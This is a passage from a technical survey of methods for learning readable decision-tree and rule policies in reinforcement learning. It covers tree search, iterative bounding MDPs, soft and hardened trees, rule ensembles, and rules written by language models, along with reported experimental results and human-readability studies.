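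The method in *In Search of Trees*, by Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, offers a guarantee even though it can only run the system, not inspect its model. The algorithm goes through all trees up to a given size, runs each one from chosen starting states, and keeps the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps or, for a task such as balancing a pole, the one that lasts longest.

Trying every tree would take too long, so the algorithm skips those that would repeat a run it has already seen. Suppose the current tree tests whether a feature is at least 1, and the lowest value to pass the test during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would send every state in the run the same way, so the run would be identical. The algorithm therefore jumps to a threshold of 3. For balancing a pole with a tree of depth 2, this cut the number of trees tried from 2.2 million to 49,000, and the time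 from about three seconds to a fifth of a second.

The guarantee holds only for the chosen starting states and for a fixed grid of thresholds. A finer grid or a larger tree makes the search exponentially longer. With 20 thresholds per feature and trees of depth 3, the search took between five and eight minutes on average for the three control tasks that Demirović and colleagues tested, each of which has only a few features. The method also requires a deterministic system, in which the same tree always produces the same run from the same start, so it doesn't apply to MDPs with random outcomes.

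## How are rules learned when the transition probabilities are unknown?

Demirović and colleagues' search needs no model, but it works only because their systems are deterministic. When outcomes are random and nobody knows the probabilities, the usual approach is reinforcement learning.

Q-learning is one such method. After each step from state s to state s′ with action a and reward r, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards

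r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman equation with one observed outcome in place of the average over all possible outcomes. Likely outcomes occur more often, so over many visits the estimates come to reflect the probabilities.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The policy gives each action a probability that depends on some adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. After a batch of runs, θ changes by

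Δθ = α · Σ A · ∇ log π(a | s)

The sum is over the actions taken. Moving θ along the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) makes action a more likely in state s. A is how much better than expected things went after that action, and α sets the step size. Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely. PPO, a popular version, also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

### Why tests resist gradients

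In the rule "if the gap is below 20 metres, brake; else accelerate", raising the threshold to 20.1 changes the action only for gaps between 20 and 20.1 metres. The action stays the same in almost every state the agent has recorded, so the gradient with respect to the threshold is zero and the update does not change the threshold. The choice of feature is even harder to adjust, because there is no small step from testing the gap to testing the speed. Gradients can tune the action probabilities in a tree's leaves, but they give no information about how to change its tests.

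The earliest methods did not use gradients. In the 1970s John Holland developed learning classifier systems, which keep a population of if-then rules, strengthen those that lead to reward, and breed new rules from the strong ones. BASIL, the method for evolving rule lists, belongs to the same tradition. UTree, from the 1990s, grows a decision tree during learning and splits a leaf when the agent's experience suggests that two leaves would predict Q-values better. More recent methods are mostly designed to make rules trainable with the algorithms developed for neural networks.

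### Turning tests into actions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) changes the problem rather than the shape of the policy, by wrapping the original MDP, called the base MDP, in a larger one. The larger MDP's state includes a lower and an upper bound on each feature, which at first span the feature's whole range. The agent can take an ordinary action or, for a small reward penalty, test a feature against a threshold. If the feature is at or below the threshold, the threshold becomes the new upper bound; otherwise, it becomes the new lower bound. An ordinary action has its usual effect and also resets all the bounds.

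Any deterministic policy that depends only on the bounds is a decision tree. The bounds record the results of the tests so far, so they mark a position in the tree. That position is an internal node if the policy selects another test and a leaf if it selects an ordinary action.

In the two-route example, let step be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that step 1 becomes 0.5 and step 2 becomes 1. Each test compares a feature with the midpoint of its current bounds and costs 0.1. Suppose that training produces this policy:

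| Bounds on step | Policy's response |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Test whether step is at most 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Play L |
| 0 to 0.5 | Test whether step is at most 0.25 |
| 0 to 0.25 | Play L |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Play R |

To extract the tree, a program looks up the learned policy's response to the widest bounds, makes that test the root, and repeats the lookup for both possible results until every branch ends in L or R. The resulting tree has two tests. It plays R at step 1 and L otherwise, which earns 10 from the start. The tree reproduces the learned policy exactly, so the neural network that learned it is no longer needed.

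A run with this tree takes five tests, two for each of the first two moves and one for the last. The agent collects 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, compared with 9 for "always R", which needs no tests. If each test subtracted more than 0.2, "always R" would be better, because the five tests would subtract more than the 1 they add to the return.

Standard reinforcement learning needs one change to work on this problem, because the bounds reset after every ordinary action. The next observation is then the same whether the action was good or bad, so its value can't be used to judge the action. Topin and colleagues add a second value function that takes the full state as input and supplies the targets during training, while the policy still takes only the bounds.

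The experiments compared three versions of the method with VIPER, with 50 runs for each. In one task, the agent makes items that require other items first, and the best possible return is −4. In the other, it changes lanes to avoid potholes, and the best possible return is 50.

| Method | Items: return | Tree depth | Potholes: return | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER with an exact teacher | −4.00 | 6.0 | 46.31 | 9.2 |
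| Bounds, Q-values from a neural network | −4.08 | 4.3 | 46.92 | 5.4 |
| Bounds, PPO | −4.04 | 4.2 | 45.39 | 1.0 |
| Bounds, Q-values from nearest neighbours | −4.00 | 3.9 | 49.18 | 9.7 |

On the items task, the trees were about two levels shallower than VIPER's with almost no loss in performance. In the pothole task, one lane has no potholes but gives less reward. When a strict depth limit made the tree too shallow to steer around the potholes, the method learned to stay in the safe lane. VIPER did badly because it kept imitating a teacher that used all three lanes.

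The version without a neural network scored best. On the pothole task, the PPO version usually stopped after a single test.

### Why training on bounds often fails

The PPO version is an actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good they are. The actor receives only the bounds, while the critic receives the full state. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) tested this arrangement on seven tiny problems, each with 16 points, two features and two classes. A tree of depth 2 classifies every point correctly in each problem, but neither PPO nor a related algorithm found that tree consistently.

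To find out why, they built a version that computes every value and gradient exactly and stores the policy in a table. This version found the best tree every time. Training settled on worse trees when a neural network replaced the table, and many runs failed, though some succeeded, when one replaced the exact values. Learning a tree from bounds therefore worked on these problems, but the approximations that make it practical on larger ones often made it fail.

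A common failure was a tree with no tests. The two-route example shows how this can happen. No tree with a single test earns more than 9, so a first test incurs a penalty of 0.1 without improving on "always R". It helps only once a second test and all three leaves are right, so the agent learns early in training to avoid tests. As the probability of choosing a test falls, the agent tries tests less often, and the updates that could raise that probability shrink too.

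The deeper difficulty is partial observability, where the agent sees only part of the state and the problem becomes a partially observable MDP. Agents usually handle this by remembering what they have seen, but a decision tree chooses each action from the current observation alone. It also can't randomise, which the best policy without memory may need to do. Finding good policies under these restrictions is an open problem even without trees.

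In the two-route example, the bounds "step is between 0.5 and 1" cover the last move on both routes, so the best action at those bounds depends on the rest of the tree, as it did for OMDT. The value of playing L there therefore keeps changing as the learning agent changes its policy elsewhere.

This problem doesn't arise in classification, because the answer given for one example doesn't affect which example comes next. The mix of examples behind any set of bounds is therefore fixed, and Kohler and colleagues prove that the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP whose states are the bounds. They give an algorithm that provably approaches the best tree for such problems, but no equivalent for sequential decisions. Even for classification, the number of possible states limits the method. With 10 features, 5 possible thresholds for each and up to 3 tests in a row, there can be as many as a million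 sets of bounds.

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, a later paper by the same researchers, reaches a similar conclusion on sequential tasks with known optimal trees. Reinforcement learning failed to find those trees, but it consistently found optimal trees when the task was fully observable.

### Soft trees and what hardening loses

Another way round the missing gradient is to blur the tests. In a differentiable or "soft" tree, a state doesn't go left or right but partly both ways. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, use nodes of this form:

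μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β · x − φ)))

Here x is the list of features, β is the list of their weights, φ is the threshold and α is the steepness. If μ is 0.7, the policy averages the two branches' action probabilities, with a weight of 0.7 on one branch and 0.3 on the other. Every parameter now has a gradient, so PPO can train the tree like a neural network. In a small four-state example, Silva and colleagues found that Q-learning had five points where training could stall, only one of which was the correct threshold. The policy gradient had only one such point, very close to the correct threshold, so they recommend it for these trees.

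A soft tree is hard to read because each node mixes several features and every leaf contributes to every decision. Silva and colleagues therefore harden the tree after training. In each node, they keep only the feature with the largest weight and divide the threshold by that weight. In each leaf, they keep only the most probable action.

Hardening can change the policy a lot. Suppose a node tests whether 0.6 × position + 0.5 × speed is above 0.5. Hardening drops speed and tests only whether position is above 0.83. A state with position and speed both at 0.7 has a weighted sum of 0.77, so it passes the soft test easily but fails the hardened one. It then goes down the other branch, which was not trained to handle it.

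These are the average returns of the best policies they found, with trees of up to 32 leaves and lists of up to 32 rules:

| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft II mini-game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Same, hardened | 499.5 | −88.0 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Same, hardened | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
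| Tree copied from the best policy | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |

The soft versions match or beat the neural network on almost every task. The hardened versions, which are the ones people would read, lose most of their return on the lunar lander. They still do better than trees fitted by plain copying.

Other researchers had less success with differentiable trees. Vos and Verwer ran them on their 13 small MDPs but left them out of the comparison because the trees did no better than a random policy. Without the scores, it isn't clear whether the training or the hardening caused the failure. In cart-pole experiments by Marton, Grams and colleagues, described next, soft trees scored a perfect 500, but their hardened versions averaged 128, far below Silva and colleagues' 499.5. Part of the gap may come from reporting, since Silva and colleagues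 selected their best agents, while Marton and colleagues averaged over five training runs.

### Training a hard tree directly

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, keep the tree hard throughout training, so it needs no hardening afterwards. At each node, their method, SYMPOL, stores a score and a threshold for every feature but tests only the feature with the highest score. It computes a smooth value between 0 and 1 from the difference between that feature and its threshold, then rounds the value to 0 or 1. The policy is therefore always an ordinary tree with one feature per test.

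The rounding and the choice of the highest score have no useful gradient, so SYMPOL uses the straight-through operator. The policy uses the rounded values when it acts, but the algorithm computes the update as if the rounding weren't there.

Suppose a feature is 0.6 and its threshold is 0.5. The smooth value is about 0.52, which rounds to 1, so the state takes the upper branch. The true gradient with respect to the threshold is zero, so SYMPOL uses the gradient of the smooth value, which has a size of about 0.25. If the upper branch keeps giving poor results, the threshold gradually rises past 0.6 and the state switches to the other branch. The scores that determine which feature to test change in the same way. Because this isn't the true gradient of the tree's return, an update can make the policy worse.

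Trees are particularly hard to train stably, because changing the top test can send many states to different leaves at once. SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training goes on, ending with 128 times as much as at the start, and averages its gradients over larger batches. The critic, which only helps with training, remains a neural network.

Marton and colleagues trained each method for a million steps and averaged its results over 25 test runs. For comparison, they also trained a neural network and copied it into trees with a simplified version of VIPER. The last column gives the average tree size across all their tasks, counting tests and leaves.

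| Policy | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar lander | Mountain Car | Pendulum | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 | 50.5 |
| Hardened soft tree | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 | 16.5 |
| Copied tree, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 | 60.3 |
| Copied tree, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 | 291.6 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 | – |

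SYMPOL's trees start with up to 255 nodes, but many of their tests are redundant and can be pruned without changing the policy. On pendulum, SYMPOL did far better than copying with a smaller tree. It also did well on grid tasks with categorical features, which suit yes-or-no tests. In a grid with a gap in a strip of lava, it scored 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the neural network and at most 0.799 for the copied trees.

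Marton and colleagues describe SYMPOL as having no "information loss", meaning only that the tree people read is the tree that training optimised. The tree can still perform worse than a neural network. On the lunar lander, it scored −57 and the network scored 241. Ringer and Tokic's pruned copy, with 32 leaves (63 nodes), scored 206.4 on a similar landing task. The set-ups may differ in training time and other details, but the comparison suggests that careful copying can still beat direct training.

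Their printed tree for Mountain Car is easier to understand than ORCAID's two formulas for the same problem. Its main rule is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, which builds up speed with every swing. The car's position mostly determines how hard to accelerate. Such trees can also show that an agent has learned the wrong goal.

When the model is unknown, VIPER's teacher has to learn from experience, and VIPER may end up copying a bad policy. This weakness didn't show in Vos and Verwer's tests of OMDT, where value iteration gave VIPER a perfect teacher. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares VIPER with DTPO, which trains trees with policy gradients. VIPER often did better when its teacher, a neural network trained by Q-learning, found a good policy, as on Frozenlake. On 3D navigation and on tiger and antelope, the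 teacher failed, so VIPER failed too. Copying also used about 4.7 million steps of experience on top of the teacher's training.

### Rules that add up to a Q-value

*Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps Q-learning but replaces the table or neural network with rules. Each action has its own set of rules, and each rule adds or subtracts a fixed amount when its condition holds. The total is the action's Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

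Five rules are enough to reproduce the whole Q-table of the two-route example:

- For R: add 9 always; add 1 if side is left and step is 1; subtract 9 if side is left and step is 2.
- For L: add 10 if side is start; add 10 if side is left and step is 2.

At the last step on the left, R gets 9 − 9 = 0 and L gets 10, so the agent plays L.

The method learns rules by boosting, which needs no gradient through their conditions. It adds one rule at a time, chosen to reduce the remaining error, and then recalculates all the weights. The Q-learning targets change as the agent improves, so the algorithm later replaces rules. It drops the rule with the smallest weight, searches for a better one, and keeps the change if the error falls.

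With ten rules per action, these were the average returns over ten runs:

| Task | Rules | Q-table | Neural network (Q-learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −147.7 | −149.0 | −147.5 |
| Cliff walk | −13.0 | −13.0 | −13.0 |
| Taxi | −21.5 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| Postman, 4×4 grid | 34.3 | 34.8 | 23.0 |
| Postman, 5×5 grid | 32.5 | 35.8 | 33.8 |
| Postman, 7×7 grid | 28.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 |

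The rules performed competitively on most tasks but did badly on Taxi, where the agent has to fetch a passenger and take them to one of several places. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed number of rules. But more rules don't always help. On Mountain Car, the agent earned more reward with 10 rules per action than with 5, 20 or 50, although it reached the goal most reliably with 50.

A rule in a decision list gives an action, but a rule here gives only part of a score. To know what the agent will do, a reader has to find every rule that applies, add up the weights for each action and compare the totals. For example, when a blackjack player holds 20 with no ace that can count as 11 and the dealer shows 9, one rule adds 0.349 to the value of sticking, another subtracts 0.538 from it, and a third subtracts 0.769 from the value of taking a card. Sticking scores higher, although the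 two rules for sticking would suggest taking a card if read on their own.

Yang and colleagues explain the rules one at a time, which can be misleading. They take the weight of −0.538 for a similar hand with an ace as a sign that drawing another card might be better even on 20. This weight alone can't show that, because it applies to every hand up to 20 and its effect depends on all the other rules.

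### Searching for a scheduling program

Local search can also find rules without gradients. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) apply it to job shop scheduling in *Scheduling That Speaks*. Each job is a series of operations on particular machines, and a machine can do only one operation at a time. The aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules, such as "do the shortest operation next". Hu and colleagues' system, ProRL, learns a short program that switches between five such rules as the situation changes.

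ProRL handles the structure of the program and its numbers separately:

1. Make several random changes to the current program, such as replacing one branch or swapping one dispatching rule for another.
2. For each new program, try different numbers in its conditions and run the schedule to see how long it takes. A statistical model of the results so far suggests which numbers to try next.
3. Keep the best program, including the old one if nothing beats it, and repeat.

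The search uses only the final length of the schedule, so it doesn't need to estimate how much each of the many earlier decisions contributed to it. This estimate is difficult to make when training a neural network with PPO, because the reward arrives only when the last job is done.

The table shows how much longer the schedules were than the best known ones for one standard set of problems. The fixed-rule column uses whichever of the five rules worked best on each problem. CP-SAT is a general-purpose solver that was given an hour per problem.

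| Jobs × machines | Best fixed rule | PPO choosing rules | ProRL | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

ProRL beat the solver only on the largest problems. It trained faster than PPO, taking about 22 minutes on average compared with 70. However, Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each problem, using 10,000 attempts at the same set of jobs they later tested it on. The results therefore don't show how well a program would handle jobs it wasn't trained on.

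ProRL limits its programs to a depth of 4, and the one that Hu and colleagues print has only two conditions:

*If 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0, choose the job with the most work remaining;*

*else if −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST > 0, choose the job with the fewest operations remaining;*

*else choose the job with the shortest next operation.*

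AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure how unequal the machine loads, remaining job times and remaining operation times are, although their names refer to "balance". Each is the difference between the largest and smallest value, divided by the largest.

Suppose AO is 0.4, ST is 0.9 and the other three features are 0.5. The first sum is −0.62 and the second is 0.46, so the program picks the job with the fewest operations remaining. If ST falls to 0.5, the first sum rises to 0.12, and the program picks the job with the most work remaining. A reader can check this with a calculator, so the policy is explicit and close to simulatable in Lipton's sense.

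The conditions under which the program uses each dispatching rule are much harder to put into words. Hu and colleagues summarise the first condition as favouring the job with the most work remaining when many operations are available and their lengths are similar. This summary matches the signs of two weights, but it isn't equivalent to the condition, which can fail even when ST is 0 if AM and JD are large enough, and can hold even when ST is 1 if LD and AO are large enough. A supervisor who objected to the program would have to dispute a number such as 0.84, and nothing in the program explains why it isn't 0.7.

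## Can language models write the rules?

A search picked the numbers in the scheduling program, so nobody can explain them. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might write clearer rules. It can read a game's manual and write conditions such as "oxygen is low", which readers can understand without explanation.

A rule written by a language model is itself a readable policy only if a program executes it. Suppose the model writes "if step is 1, R; else L" for the two-route example. If a program executes this rule, the player earns 10 every time. If the rule is instead pasted into the model's prompt and the model is asked for each move, it will probably play L, R, L, but it could misread the step or depart from the rule and play R first. The policy is then the model together with its prompt, and the rule is only one influence on it. Papers describe the rules as interpretable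 in both cases.

### Rules that choose among skills

Emunds and colleagues execute their rules. They gave the language model GPT-4o a video game's manual and a list of the objects that the program can detect. They asked it for a few skills, a reward function for training each one, and a function that chooses between them. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers while avoiding sharks and enemy submarines. The strict version of the rules for this game is:

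*If oxygen is low or all divers are on board, surface; else if an enemy is close, fight; else if a diver is available, rescue; else fight.*

The conditions exclude each other only because the rules are ordered, so this is a decision list. It has four conditions and checks three of them per decision on average. NUDGE, an earlier method whose rules choose individual moves such as firing left, needs 46 conditions for the same game and checks about 24 per decision. But the shorter list leaves out steering and aiming, which neural networks handle instead.

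A reader can see which skill is active and why, and can tell from the reward function what the skill was trained to do. But the reader can't see how the skill chooses its moves. "Fight" is a label for a network trained to hit enemies, and the rule can't guarantee that the network will hit them.

The table shows average results over six training runs for Emunds and colleagues' agents and the single network. BlendRL combines hand-written rules for individual moves with a neural network. Completion figures above 100% presumably mean the agent went on to the next level.

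| Agent | Seaquest: score | Divers rescued | Divers rescued, no enemies | Kangaroo: level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neural network | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% |
| Skills, chosen by a network | 2,101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% |
| Skills, strict rules | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% |
| Skills, loose rules | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% |

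Most of the improvement in the Seaquest score comes from dividing the task into skills, since a network that chooses among the same skills scores almost as well as the rules. The strict rules helped much more when the researchers removed all enemies without retraining the agents. The condition "an enemy is close" is then never true, so the agent goes after divers. On Kangaroo, both older methods got further than the new one, which Emunds and colleagues attribute to extensive hand-written logic in the older methods.

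The researchers' own rules also needed human work. They kept most of the language model's structure but set thresholds, reordered some rules and simplified the rewards. These changes are substantial, since reordering a decision list can change what it does.

In the loose version, a network chooses among the skills that the rules allow. The agent surfaced about 70% of the time when the rules allowed it, and rescued a diver about 30% of the time when they allowed that. The network's choices matter, because the agent did clearly worse when it chose at random among the allowed skills.

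### Rules that only start the training

Rules can also control an agent during training and then disappear. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 write policies for small grid worlds. For a task in which the agent has to unlock a door, the rules are, in order of priority:

1. If an open door is ahead, go through it.
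2. If a closed or locked door is ahead, try to open it.
3. If a key is ahead, pick it up.
4. If a key is visible, move towards it.
5. If a door is visible, move towards it.
6. Otherwise, explore.

A careful reader can see that this condensed version never checks whether the agent has the key, so an agent that reaches the locked door without the key would keep trying to open the door. Some of the model's policies did get stuck, for example by walking in circles. The researchers then described the failure to the model and asked for a new version. The easiest task needed no corrections and the hardest needed about six.

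A neural network first learns from demonstrations produced by running the rules, then continues with Q-learning. Early in training, the agent follows the rules on a quarter of its steps, and this share later falls to 2.5%. The final policy is the network, so no part of it is readable.

For a longer task with a key, a door and a box, the language model wrote eight rules that were already optimal. Someone who wanted a readable policy could have run them as they were. However, the rules need more information than the network, which sees only a 7-by-7 area. They use the full state of the grid and ready-made commands such as "go to the key".

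Kadkol and Wong then damaged these rules by replacing one or two at a time with random moves. Their preferred method teaches the network which states are promising, but not which actions to copy. With random moves in place of "go to the box", the rules earned a return of about 0.2, but the network eventually reached about 0.9. A network trained without rules stayed near zero. When the network instead learned from the damaged rules' actions, its return collapsed partway through training. When only one rule was damaged, the return recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7.

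The network that reached 0.9 had learned to find the box, which the damaged rules couldn't do. Anyone using those rules to predict the finished agent's behavior would therefore be wrong in the situations where it had improved.

### Rules for stopping a run

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also executes its rules, but only to stop an agent that will probably fail. The agent is a language model that fixes software bugs. The rules come from 180 complete runs, so the data are sequential, but the method doesn't solve an MDP. It labels each run a success or a failure and looks for rules that distinguish the two while a run is still going.

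A language model proposes conditions, such as a tool reporting an error or the agent repeating an action. Varying their thresholds and time windows expands the set to 5,356 conditions, and a local search combines some of them into rules. The final monitor has seven rules built from ten conditions, and it fires at any step where at least one rule applies.

A single warning isn't enough to stop the run. The monitor keeps a running total of evidence, E, which starts at 1 and changes at every step:

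E ← E · exp(λX) / (1 − p + p · exp(λ))

X is 1 if the monitor issues a warning and 0 if it doesn't. Chen and colleagues use p = 0.78 and λ ≈ 0.33, so each warning multiplies E by about 1.07 and each step without one multiplies it by about 0.77. One step without a warning therefore cancels roughly four warnings. The monitor stops the run if E reaches 100 at step 50 or later. If it issued a warning at every step, it would stop the run at step 73.

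Without the monitor, the coding agent would have solved 22 of 120 new tasks and failed the other 98. The monitor stopped 29 of the failures and three of the successes, which saved 34% of the text the model would otherwise have processed. The success rate was 21.6% among the runs allowed to finish, compared with 18.3% without the monitor. But the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19, so the benefit is less processing. The false-alarm rate of 13.6% is uncertain because it is based on only 22 successful runs.

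The reasons for stopping are readable, but a reader has to add up warnings over many steps. The coding agent's own choices are no easier to understand than before.

### A new rule at every step

Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, put the rules in the prompt. Their agent decides how to use a limited resource, such as the number of heat warnings that officials can issue in a summer. At each step:

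1. A language model reads a description of the current state and writes down some thoughts.
2. It proposes five rules.
3. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, picks one of them.
4. The language model chooses an action, with the selected rule in its prompt, and writes an explanation.

One rule is to issue a warning when the heat index is above 105°F and at least three warnings remain. A note with the rule gives the reason it applies, which is that four warnings remain and the index is 107°F.

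Each rule is easy to read, but the model writes new rules at every step, so there is no fixed list to check in advance. The reader also can't see why the network selected one rule over the other four.

The tests simulated heat warnings and two versions of a task in which hospitals assign monitoring devices to new mothers, with three training runs per method. The agent earned more reward than the same language model reasoning without the selection network, and more than a neural network trained with PPO for the same 2,000 steps. With 100,000 steps, PPO beat the agent on both hospital tasks but still did worse on heat warnings. The rule-based agent therefore learns quickly, but it isn't always the best choice when running many more simulation steps is practical.

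### Choosing rules by their length

A fixed collection of rules is easier to inspect. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds one for language models that answer questions by calling software tools, often several in a row. Whenever the model fails, another call to a language model compares the failed attempt with a correct one and writes an if-then rule. For example, after one failed search for a person's maternal grandfather, the new rule was to look up the intermediate relatives first.

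This produces many overlapping rules. To choose among them, Gao and colleagues use minimum description length, a principle that favours the shortest combined description of the rules and the data. They minimise:

α · (total length of the rules) − [ k · ln(k/n) + (n − k) · ln(1 − k/n) ]

Here n is the number of recorded failures, k is the number that the rules correct, and α sets the weight on length. Suppose that α = 1 and the rules correct 90 of 100 failures, which makes the second part 32.5. If a rule of length 8 accounts for ten of those corrections, deleting it saves 8 but raises the second part by 17.5, to 50.0, so the rule is worth keeping. If it accounts for only one correction, deleting it still saves 8 and raises the second part by only 2.1, so the rule should be deleted.

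The formula is flawed because it gives the same score for correcting 10 failures out of 100 as for correcting 90, and the best score for correcting none. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting none would minimise this part of the formula, but argue that the search never gets there because it starts from a set of rules that works well. That argument requires the starting set to correct more than half of the failures. Below that point, deleting a useful rule can improve the score.

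The method did improve accuracy in practice. These are the percentages of correct answers from Llama 3.2, a small language model, on two sets of tool-use tasks:

| Method | ToolHop | ToolHop, unseen tools | BFCL | BFCL, unseen tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 26.5 | 35.1 | 50.1 | 45.0 |
| Similar solved examples in the prompt | 29.9 | 37.9 | 54.5 | 46.6 |
| Automatically improved prompt | 27.6 | 35.9 | 52.2 | 45.5 |
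| All proposed rules | 27.6 | 42.1 | 54.8 | 47.6 |
| Rules after selection | 31.1 | 43.1 | 56.6 | 48.5 |

Selection reduced the number of rules from 72 to 67 on ToolHop and from 151 to 121 on BFCL. For each question, the system retrieves the most relevant rules and adds them to the prompt. It also stores each rule in a coded form. It uses this form to measure length and find relevant rules, but never executes it. Gao and colleagues say that executing rules directly would be too brittle for questions in ordinary language.

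The effect of the rules depends on which model uses them. On ToolHop, the rules learned from Llama 3.2's failures raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini from 53.2% to 57.4%, but GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 58.1% to 57.4%. A person can read the collection to see what advice a model may receive, but can't tell from it how the model will respond.

### Training the model and the rules together

*Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (Ye and Yu, 2026) updates both the rules and the model during training. The agent makes eight attempts at a task with the highest-rated rules in its prompt. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make the actions from the better attempts more likely. A separate language model compares the attempts with earlier successes and adds, edits, merges, upvotes or downvotes rules. Rules whose rating falls too low are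 deleted.

Ye and Yu tested this on simulated household chores (AlfWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Method | AlfWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Written reflections in the prompt | 21.8 | 21.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without rules | 57.8 | 56.2 |
| Rules and reinforcement learning together | 61.5 | 64.1 |

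The combined method did best overall, though reinforcement learning alone was better at two of the six types of chore. Progress slowed when the researchers stopped updating the rules early in training, which suggests that the rules need updating as the model changes.

However, most of the improvement already comes from reinforcement learning without rules, which stores what the model learns in weights that nobody can read. Ye and Yu also want the model to gradually absorb reliable behaviour. If that works, the rules will describe less of the agent's behaviour as training goes on.

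### Does the model do what the rule says?

A program that executes a rule automatically selects the action or skill the rule specifies, but a language model that reads the rule may not follow it. Someone has to check whether it does, and the three papers on prompted rules offer little evidence on this.

Tec and colleagues had a language model judge whether each rule was compatible with the action taken, and it answered yes at every step. This could mean that the agent always followed its rules, or that the judge would have approved any rule. Tec and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows the limits of this kind of check.

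Another of their experiments gives some reason for doubt. During training, the agent normally earns extra reward if the judge finds its rule specific enough to predict the best action and clearly relevant to the current state. Without this extra reward, the rules scored much worse on both counts, but the agent issued heat warnings just as well. The language model may therefore have relied on something other than the rule, which it could easily do because its prompt also includes the state and its earlier thoughts. The evidence isn't conclusive, since results on this task were noisy and a language model scored the rules.

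Gao and colleagues test each new rule by adding it to the prompt and repeating the question that the model got wrong. They keep the rule only if the result improves. This is better evidence that a rule has an effect, although a second attempt can also succeed by luck. The test doesn't show that the model followed the rule, because they check only the result. Ye and Yu report no test of whether actions follow the rules. Running their finished agent without rules would at least show whether it still uses them.

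A more direct test would change only the rule and keep everything else the same. At a heat index of 107°F, an agent that follows "warn above 105°F" should issue a warning. If someone raises the threshold to 110°F, the same agent should not issue a warning at 107°F. None of the three papers reports a test like this.

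## Can people follow the rules, and do they decide better with them?

A language model can fail to follow a rule in its prompt, and a person can misread a rule or ignore it. Only experiments with people can show whether a policy is readable in practice. Most of these experiments test whether people can work out what a policy does, and one series also tests whether they make better decisions when they can see the rules.

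### Working out a single action

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a hardened tree, a hardened rule list and a neural network simplified so that people could do its arithmetic by hand. For each policy, the participants worked out the action in five states and then rated how readable and usable the policy was.

People finished faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both more highly. The differences were statistically clear despite the small sample. When the participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. Silva and colleagues report only ratings and times, not accuracy, so some of the quick answers may have been wrong.

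The pole task has four features with physical meanings, such as the angle of the pole. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, ran a similar test on a tree whose features have no meaning to a reader. The tree plays the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. A neural network first compresses the screen into 16 unnamed numbers, and the tree tests those. One path through it reads:

*If F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08, take action 7.*

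Fifty people each worked out the tree's action in four trials. The researchers recorded their accuracy and speed, and asked how much they trusted the tree. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust. But anyone who can compare two numbers can follow this path without knowing whether F13 relates to ghosts. In Lipton's terms, the tree is simulatable but not decomposable. Qian and colleagues leave assigning meanings to the features for future work.

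Their accuracy measure also compares people's answers with the tree's, not with those of the neural network that the tree imitates. In one version of their spacecraft-landing task, the tree agreed with the network in only 78% of states.

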